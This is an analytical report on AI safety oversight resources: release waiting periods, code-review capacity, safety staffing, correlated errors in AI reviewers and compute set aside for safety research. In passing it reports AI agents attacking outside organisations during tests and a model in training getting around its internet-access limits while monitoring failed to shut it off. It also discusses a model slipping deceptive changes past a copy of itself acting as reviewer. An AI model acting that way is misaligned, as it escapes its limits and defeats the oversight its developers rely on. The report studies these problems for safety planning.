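| None | 0% | 30 days | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 23% | 44 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 100% | 90 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 150% | 120 days | 4 |

The last column shows why Amodei calls the waiting period a speed limit. It covers the case where AI is good enough at research to build a successor almost instantly, but each generation needs the help of the one before. A 60-day wait would still limit development to about six generations a year. Building a model today takes much longer than two weeks, so a 14-day wait is a small part of the total time. It would become the main constraint only if the building time fell below 14 days.

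These figures hold only if the wait applies to every new model. Amodei's proposal covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's trial covers one that advances the frontier. A company could stay below either threshold by making many improvements that are each too small to count. Someone also has to decide when training ends, since developers can run unfinished versions of a model and often continue to adjust a finished one. If a company could use a nearly complete version for research, it could get much of the new model's help before the 14 days began.

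### How much the delays slow AI down

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how far these measures would push back two milestones. One is the full automation of AI research, and the other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work |
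|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The wait delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by nearly twice as much. The second delay is probably longer because the effect builds up once AI does most of the research and each generation depends more heavily on the one before.

The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps its rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, though the company has so far described it as an experiment. Both estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses the high uncertainty. They allow a rough comparison of the measures but can't be used to predict when either milestone will arrive.

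In the same model, the pretraining delay of at least six weeks pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can improve their methods, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

This is consistent with Amodei's claim that six weeks is substantial, because he was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Neither measure includes what the company learned or fixed during the delay. If Anthropic used the six weeks to close a flaw that would have let someone steal its next model, the delay was worth far more than 2 or 3 days. If it fixed only trivial issues, the delay may have been worth less.

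Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international agreement, so he welcomes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Low estimates for the existing measures suit Lifland's case that companies should do more, but it seems unlikely that postponing one training run could delay AI by anything close to six weeks while the rest of the company's research continued.

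### Dates that outsiders cannot check

As the blog Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. The best evidence that the company postponed a run is the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. In it, the company listed the delay among the risks to investors, said it would last "more than a month" and gave protection against weight theft as the reason. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critical blogger believes the company postponed a run. But outsiders can't confirm the dates from the prospectus.

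Tech Trenches also doubts that the delay cost Anthropic much, since its products arrived on schedule. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. The rise is weak evidence about the cost, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forced index funds to buy it.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because it restricts what a model does inside the company. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge the line between capability research and safety research, but it doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. The line is also unclear in places. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also produces a better research assistant. A company that classifies its own projects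 could exempt a good deal of useful capability research as safety work without lying.

A log would solve part of this problem. If Anthropic recorded the date and purpose of each job that used the new model, embedded evaluators could examine a sample of jobs and interview the people who ran them. But they would also need to see the work itself, and Mowshowitz reports that companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who could read the log but not the code behind it could check when capability research was recorded as starting, but not whether a job labelled as safety work was actually safety work.

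## People who review

Evaluators with full access to a company's code still have to read it, as do the company's own reviewers. Their time is limited, and AI has sharply increased the number of changes they have to examine. When changes arrive faster than people can examine them, either the changes wait or each one gets less attention.

Suppose engineers submit 100 changes a day and reviewers can examine 120. If the reviewers fall behind on a busy day, they can catch up on a quiet one. Now suppose AI doubles submissions to 200 while a reorganisation cuts review capacity to 100. If the reviewers keep to their usual standard, the backlog grows by 100 changes a day. After 30 days, 3,000 changes are waiting, and clearing them would take another 30 days even if nobody submitted anything new. If the company won't let changes wait, the reviewers can give each one only half as much attention.

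The effect of cutting review capacity depends on how many changes are arriving at the time. If 100 arrive each day, losing 20 reviews a day only uses up spare capacity, and the reviewers can still just about keep up. If 200 arrive, there is no spare capacity, so the same cut leaves 20 more changes unreviewed each day.

Spare capacity is also useful in quiet periods, because work arrives unevenly. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the case where changes arrive at random, at an average of λ a day, and review times also vary at random, with an average capacity of μ a day. As long as μ is larger than λ, the average time from submission to the end of review is 1/(μ − λ) days. With 100 changes arriving each day, the formula gives these results:

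| Review capacity per day | Average time to finish a review | Average number of changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.05 days | 5 |
| 110 | 0.1 days | 10 |
| 102 | 0.5 days | 50 |
| 100 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The formula treats the whole review team as a single desk, so the figures would differ in a real company, but delays would still rise steeply as spare capacity disappeared. At a capacity of 120, reviewers are idle a sixth of the time, and a manager looking for savings could easily mistake that time for waste.

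A company can also sort changes by risk and give its reviewers only the riskiest ones. Suppose 10 of the day's 200 changes contain a serious flaw. Reviewers who hurry through all 200 might catch five of the flaws. If they read only 100 changes and catch 80% of the flaws in them, they will catch more than five only if those 100 include at least seven of the ten flawed changes. Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of sorting, since only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts its software flags reaches a person.

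### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on what happens to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the main codebase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

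The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Their output hardly changed when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

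Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by handing review over to software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than these percentages because the total was also growing. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 it was producing about 310 in the same length of time, and about 99 of those had no human review, a ninefold increase.

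The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading and approved the rest to keep up. But a reviewer may also read a change closely and find nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems. The records show who commented but not how long anyone spent reading.

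The delays fit the first explanation better. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, and that figure later fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the figure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company had shortened its overall delays by sending fewer changes through careful review, which was still slower than before the surge.

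Reviewers don't seem to have been less strict with AI's work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored were just as likely to get a human review as the others, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. Review therefore more likely thinned because of the total load, and the company's decision to let software approve some changes, than because reviewers were more lenient towards AI.

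Despite this, quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change also fell a little. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, relative to new features.

This is good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults, but weaker evidence that review can safely be reduced. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. Merge rates mean less once software gives some of the approvals. If the share of faulty changes stays the same while the number of changes triples, the number of faulty ones triples too. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new. They write that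 their measures don't capture defects, incidents or long-term maintainability.

The study also doesn't establish exactly how much AI contributed to the extra output, because developers chose when to adopt it and how heavily to use it. It covers only one company, which didn't limit spending on AI tools. That company sells customer-support software, and faults in it tend to annoy customers, who then complain. But an error in the code that monitors a frontier model could go unnoticed for months, because its only effect might be that some alerts never arrive.

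### Review at AI developers

Public code from AI developers shows a similar pattern in less detail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI-written code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024, before agentic coding tools came into use. The rate for pull requests with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

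That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. Among "fleet operators", contributors who direct fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, already unusually low, to below 30%. The fall is smaller, to about 40%, when the analysis follows the same active repositories throughout. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

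If AI research depends more on people who each run many agents, their habits will matter more than the average. But these figures cover only public repositories, and frontier companies keep their most important code private. They may review it more strictly because it is valuable, or less strictly because they are in a hurry.

Review can also be weakest where the author knows the code least. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Project members closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. They approved those from contributors with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The pattern was the opposite for pull requests made without AI, where outsiders waited longer. AI-generated code may look polished enough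 to reassure reviewers who would otherwise check a newcomer's work closely, though the study did not test this.

### Counting safety staff

An oversight budget pays for code reviewers, but also for people who design tests for dangerous capabilities, investigate strange behaviour and decide what a company should tell the public. AI companies don't publish how many such people they employ.

In 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working on safety full-time, according to the column, which Mint republished. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

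OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none gave a figure of its own. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. xAI did not reply. The companies are probably right that the estimate is too low, since many engineers at these firms have vague titles and say little about their work online. But Glass.ai also counted some groups generously, including people on temporary safety fellowships and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the real safety staff, their share would be below 7%.

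A low share does not prove that the companies employ too few people, because nobody has established how many a frontier model requires. The count also doesn't measure workload or authority, and three hundred people who can stop a release may protect the public better than a thousand who can only advise.

### Closures and departures

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. It said the decision was made at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and about two years after the company dissolved its Superalignment team. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain,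 its head of safety.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes the change as "staff cuts", but Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. "Reorganisation" is the better-supported description, and the effect on safety depends on how well the separate leaders work together. The Hugging Face attack shows why that coordination matters. It was a cybersecurity incident, but it began in a test of the company's own models and involved hundreds of agents working together, so specialists in one subject might have understood only part of it.

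Former employees made a harsher claim about xAI. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that in early 2026, after half of the company's founders had left, a former employee told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company". The same person said that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, regarded safety measures as censorship and had pushed for a less restricted model. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a former employee calling safety a "dead org" at the company. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation to improve speed, and responded to the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job.

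The Verge's sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but xAI's Grok chatbot had generated sexualised images of children, which gives their account some support. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has also sued the company, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders.

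David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports at OpenAI, complained less about staff numbers than about the company's pace and optimism. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes at length. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and that its approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, Robinson had worked there for more than three years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's framework for severe risks.

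In one of Robinson's examples, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access in September. OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model off automatically, as it was supposed to. Robinson compared this with nuclear power stations, which are designed with backup systems so that one operator's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. On this view, hiring more people to watch alerts would be a poor substitute for a shutdown that doesn't depend on them reacting in time. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did pause after the September incident, which gives its reply some support, but Robinson was criticising this approach of acting after a failure.

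Resignations are hard to weigh as evidence. People who think a company is careful have little reason to write an essay about it, and those who leave may generalise from the part they worked in. Critics have left Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", Mint reports. Robinson's account is more useful than most because he helped write the rules that he says his company's culture undermines.

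### Moving people into safety

Anthropic, by contrast, has recently moved staff into security and safety work. On 31 August 2026, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, it said it was seconding 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. By the end of November it had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models. At that time it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, as Mathur reports.

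These numbers are large compared with Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff at the company, even if the true figure was several times higher. Adding them together could overstate the total, because some of the seconded engineers may have gone back to their products or be among those who moved later. Secondments are also temporary, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

Moving a person from writing code to reviewing it reduces the number of changes submitted and increases the number that can be reviewed. Suppose a group has eight people who each submit 25 changes a day and two who can each review 50. It produces 200 changes a day and can review 100. If two of the writers become reviewers, it produces 150 and can review 200. Hiring two new reviewers instead would give the group just enough capacity to review the original 200. The benefit of moving people is smaller if AI agents keep writing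 code after their supervisors have moved, which is increasingly likely at a company where Claude writes most of the code.

Experienced reviewers also have to train the new ones, so capacity may fall before it rises. A product engineer can probably become useful quickly at fixing security flaws, which resembles their old work, but judging whether a model is concealing its intentions is a different skill. The engineers from pretraining and reinforcement learning may be the most valuable of those Anthropic moved, because they know how the models are made and where training is likely to go wrong.

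### A separate team or everyone's job

Anthropic and Musk both say that safety is everyone's responsibility, although by most accounts their companies treat it very differently. One good argument for this idea is that the engineer who designs a training run can spot a danger while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may first see the finished model a week before launch. A safety department can also become an excuse for other people to stop thinking about safety, and if it has no power, it may do little except reassure outsiders.

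But duties shared by everyone can easily shrink without anybody deciding to cut them. If 100 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on checks, they do the equivalent of ten full-time jobs. If a deadline pushes them to spend a twentieth instead, the company loses five jobs' worth of checking, though no manager approved a cut and none will appear in the accounts. Removing five people from a dedicated team of ten would take a decision that somebody could object to. It is also almost impossible for outsiders to verify a company's promise that safety work is spread across all its teams, as the dispute over Glass.ai's count showed.

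Managers also usually judge engineers who check their own team's work by what they deliver, so a serious finding counts against them. These engineers also share their colleagues' assumptions about what could go wrong. NASA's safety offices had much the same problems before the Challenger accident, while the US Navy's submarine safety programme avoided them by keeping responsibility for safety separate from responsibility for costs and schedules.

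Engineers throughout a company are well placed to find problems, but it is safer for people who gain nothing from a launch to decide whether a problem should stop it. A developer that can protect spending on only one of these groups would do better to choose the second, even if it is small, because the first will shrink under pressure anyway. The important question about OpenAI's reorganisation is therefore whether Jain and the leaders under her can delay a model when others want to ship it. The answer isn't clear from OpenAI's statement or the reports about the team.

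### AI as reviewer

It seems natural to have AI review the extra work that AI produces, because an automated reviewer can read every change within minutes, doesn't get tired and can double its capacity whenever the company buys more compute. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review soon covered more pull requests than human reviewers had covered in some months, and the queue would have been far worse without it.

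Meta has reportedly applied the same idea to judgments about harm. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments it makes before changing its products. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision listing the risks AI had identified and the requirements for launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. The documents suggested it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

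Much depends on how the software identifies low-risk decisions. If it relies on a questionnaire filled in by the product team, the form will omit any danger the team hasn't thought of, and an AI reviewer can't assess it. A human reviewer with the same form might do no better, but could call the team and ask difficult questions. The documents describe a plan, so they don't show how many risks the automated assessments miss.

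Even an AI reviewer with full information may miss the same flaws as an AI author. Suppose a model writes code with 100 flaws. Half are slips, and a second copy of the model catches 90% of them. The other half come from a misunderstanding that both copies share, so the second copy catches none of them. It therefore misses 55 flaws in total. Adding more copies hardly helps, because they share the misunderstanding too and can catch only the five remaining slips.

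| Reviewers | Flaws that remain out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One copy of the author model | 55 |
| Two copies | 50.5 |
| Ten copies | About 50 |
| One copy and one person who misses 40% of flaws of either kind | 22 |

The person in the last row is worse than the model at catching slips, but still removes more flaws than any number of extra copies of the model, because the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A company that compared reviewers only by average accuracy could easily dismiss this person, even though this is the reviewer it needs most.

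People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities independently write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Different people made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

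AI models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even across companies. Using a competitor's model as the reviewer is therefore better than using a second copy of the model that did the work, though it gives less independence than the change of supplier suggests. Answering multiple-choice questions differs from reviewing code or spotting deception, so the 60% figure shouldn't be applied directly to either.

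A shared error is more dangerous when the model is helping to build its successor, which may inherit it. Deliberate deception would be worse. If a model tried to slip a change past review, a copy of it acting as the reviewer might recognise the change and let it through.

Automated review is still useful. It can catch the small mistakes that waste people's time, so they can concentrate on changes to training, monitoring and permissions, where an error could spread to later models. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and thoroughness of review alongside their targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a person, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. A company that waits until its reviewers are overwhelmed will end up making those choices through hurried approvals.

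Developers can also measure how much a reviewer misses by planting known flaws among the real changes and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the catch rate falls as the number of changes rises, developers have direct evidence that they need more reviewers or fewer changes. But the planted flaws should come from people, or from models very different from the reviewer, because a model is likely to plant only the kinds of flaw it can recognise.

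## Computing power and money for safety research

Safety research uses the same chips that train new models and serve paying customers. A company that wants another safety researcher has to find and train one, but it can move chips between jobs within hours. That makes compute the easiest part of an oversight budget to increase or cut. OpenAI's 2023 promise is the best-known attempt to reserve some compute for safety.

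### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that 20% "is not a small amount".

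The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI allocated compute through a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Both also had to consider the rest of OpenAI's work, so the team never had a protected compute budget.

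In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman soon returned as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. They also said that only Sutskever had enough influence to win compute for the team. A budget that depends on one person's influence can disappear when that person falls out of favour. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a public response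 to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They emphasised testing models in development more than theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI could have spent a lot on such tests and still neglected the problem it had promised to work on.

*Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's brief summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, gives a later and even lower figure of 1% to 2% of compute for the team. The New Yorker published the investigation on 6 April 2026 after a year and a half of work, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman told the magazine that some people want a leader who never changes course, but that he works in an area "where things change extremely quickly", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.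 Rapid change is a good reason to revise a research plan, but not a reserve of compute, which is meant to survive changes of priority.

The wording of OpenAI's announcement gives it a better defence. The company dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. So the promise arguably covered relevant safety work across the company, and refusing one team's requests did not necessarily break it. But only OpenAI could show how much compute other teams used for this purpose. The promise also set no minimum for any single year, so strictly speaking, nobody can prove a shortfall until the four years end in July 2027.

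### A share of what?

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. These readings differ greatly because AI companies' compute grows so fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and that amount quadrupled each year. The table shows how much of the company's total would go to safety under each reading.

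| Meaning of "20%" | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (400) | Year 3 (1,600) | Year 4 (6,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.27% |

Over four years, safety research would get 1,700 units if its allocation grew with the company's total compute, but only 20 if it got 5 units a year. The phrase "secured to date" seems to rule out the larger figure, since it bases the promise on the compute secured by July 2023. A company could therefore keep its promise exactly while the share of its compute going to safety fell by 98%.

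Fourfold growth in a year is fast but not unheard of. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion, four times as much, in the same quarter of 2026, according to Gan. Gan warns that Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs and that spending is only a rough guide to physical computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. If that stock had quadrupled every year since the promise in July 2023, a fifth of what OpenAI had then would be equivalent to about 10,600 chips, or 0.6% of the 2025 total.

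Companies add compute largely to build and run more capable models. If safety compute stays fixed, it therefore shrinks relative to the systems it is meant to cover, even if no manager orders a cut. This relative decline is fastest when those systems are changing most quickly.

The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% also depends on which total it refers to. If it is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, the team received less than half of even 5 units a year. If it is a share of the company's total in the second year, the team would have received 4 to 8 units, which might satisfy the 5-unit reading but is still far less than most people understood by "20%".

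### What companies spend now

Anthropic's published safety share, about 6% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026, is more informative than a promise because it describes actual use, but it relies on staff labelling jobs as best they could. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute in its stock-market prospectus as "a single, fungible pool" and says it plans and assesses that pool as a whole, not workload by workload. A company that keeps its accounts this way may not know its own safety share in most weeks.

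Monitoring can use more compute than research does. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring uses about 17% of the total. This spending has an advantage over the 2023 promise because it grows automatically as agents do more work. But a monitor mostly looks for problems that researchers already know how to describe. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that safety needs compute both for monitoring models in use and for the science that has to come first. A company could report a large safety budget and spend almost all of it on monitoring.

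Outsiders have tried to estimate the companies' priorities from what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify research publications by title as safety, capabilities or other work. It cautions against directly comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, since a list of papers isn't the same as a company's blog. Titles are also a poor guide to compute, because a team can write ten papers using only a few chips, and a monitor that runs on thousands may never lead to a paper.

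### How much would be enough

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the most prominent demand for a fixed share, calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this funding to be comparable to that for capabilities, and estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. The one-third figure is a judgment about balance, not a calculation of how much risk the money would remove. It applies to research budgets, which include salaries as well as chips but exclude the compute used to serve customers. If R&D took 55% of a company's compute, a third of that would be about 18% of the total. Anthropic would have to raise its 6% more than fivefold to reach a third of R&D compute.

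In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones based his analysis on what people will pay to avoid dying. He valued each life saved at about $10 million, similar to the values US agencies use to judge safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of output a year. He also noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

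Removing the risk entirely would be worth these sums, but the right amount to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes. In Jones's model, which accounts for this, spending at least 1% of output a year was justified under most of the assumptions he tried, even if people now alive gave no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, more than 13 times Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at the rate of mid-2026. The estimate is for a whole society and doesn't include a share for each company. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

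The AI Futures Project proposes that the government set two minimum shares of compute, one for serving outside customers and one for safety research, preferably transparent. Companies could use the rest for capability research, which would get at most 30% if the minimums were 50% for customers and 20% for safety. The customer minimum keeps revenue coming in. It also limits capability research, which a safety minimum alone might not do, because a company could take the extra safety compute from the share that serves customers. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, because any chips that customers didn't use would have to sit idle.

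### A model with three uses for compute

Bengio and Jones were asking how much to spend. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in a preprint of November 2026 who should give up the compute. In his model, a single lab divides its compute among capability research (a share x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that

x + s + i = 1.

At "full speed", the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. In the main version, as in his model of racing labs, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time.

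Capability research has diminishing returns, so halving its share of compute reduces its pace to 71% of what it was, not 50%. Growth in compute makes up some of the lost ground, and the lab finishes 4.1 months late. The danger in any month is

λ = (h + kv) × e^(−S).

Here v is the speed at which capability rises, and h is the danger of a month spent at the current level of capability, during which a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. k is the danger of each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress exposes the lab to h for longer, while the total danger from the steps stays the same. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves all later danger.

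The speed at which S grows is proportional to

½ + ½√(s/0.05).

At safety's starting share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns from the models it has in use. The other half depends on compute, again with diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and tripling it speeds it up by a little more than a third.

Gan then looks for the division of compute that gives the lowest risk within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in the 18 months. He assumes that this value rises with the square root of compute, so customers can give up 22% of their compute and lose only 11.5% of the value.

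| Who gets the compute | Safety's share of all compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share to safety | 14.8% | 58% |
| Customers give up more at the start and less later | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the best plan of this kind lowers it to 14%. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period to get a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The extra safety research cuts H by about 49%, both here and when the chance falls from 75% to 51%.

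Spending early works better because what a lab learns in the first month protects it in every later month. Customers also lose less, because they give up weaker models and fewer chips. In Gan's model, promising safety research 1% of compute a year for three years and most of it in the fourth would be close to the worst way to schedule a given sacrifice.

An exception is possible if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. Gan calculates that its productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold over the 18 months before it could be better to shift safety compute later relative to customers' use. OpenAI's Superalignment plan depended on something like this. The team was supposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then give it vast amounts of compute. That would have been a good reason to wait, but it wouldn't explain refusing compute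 to the people who were supposed to build the researcher.

### When customers should pay and when research should

Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't delay new capabilities, but moving one percentage point from capability research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. That gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. Under Gan's main assumptions, a unit of safety compute removes 25% more danger if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

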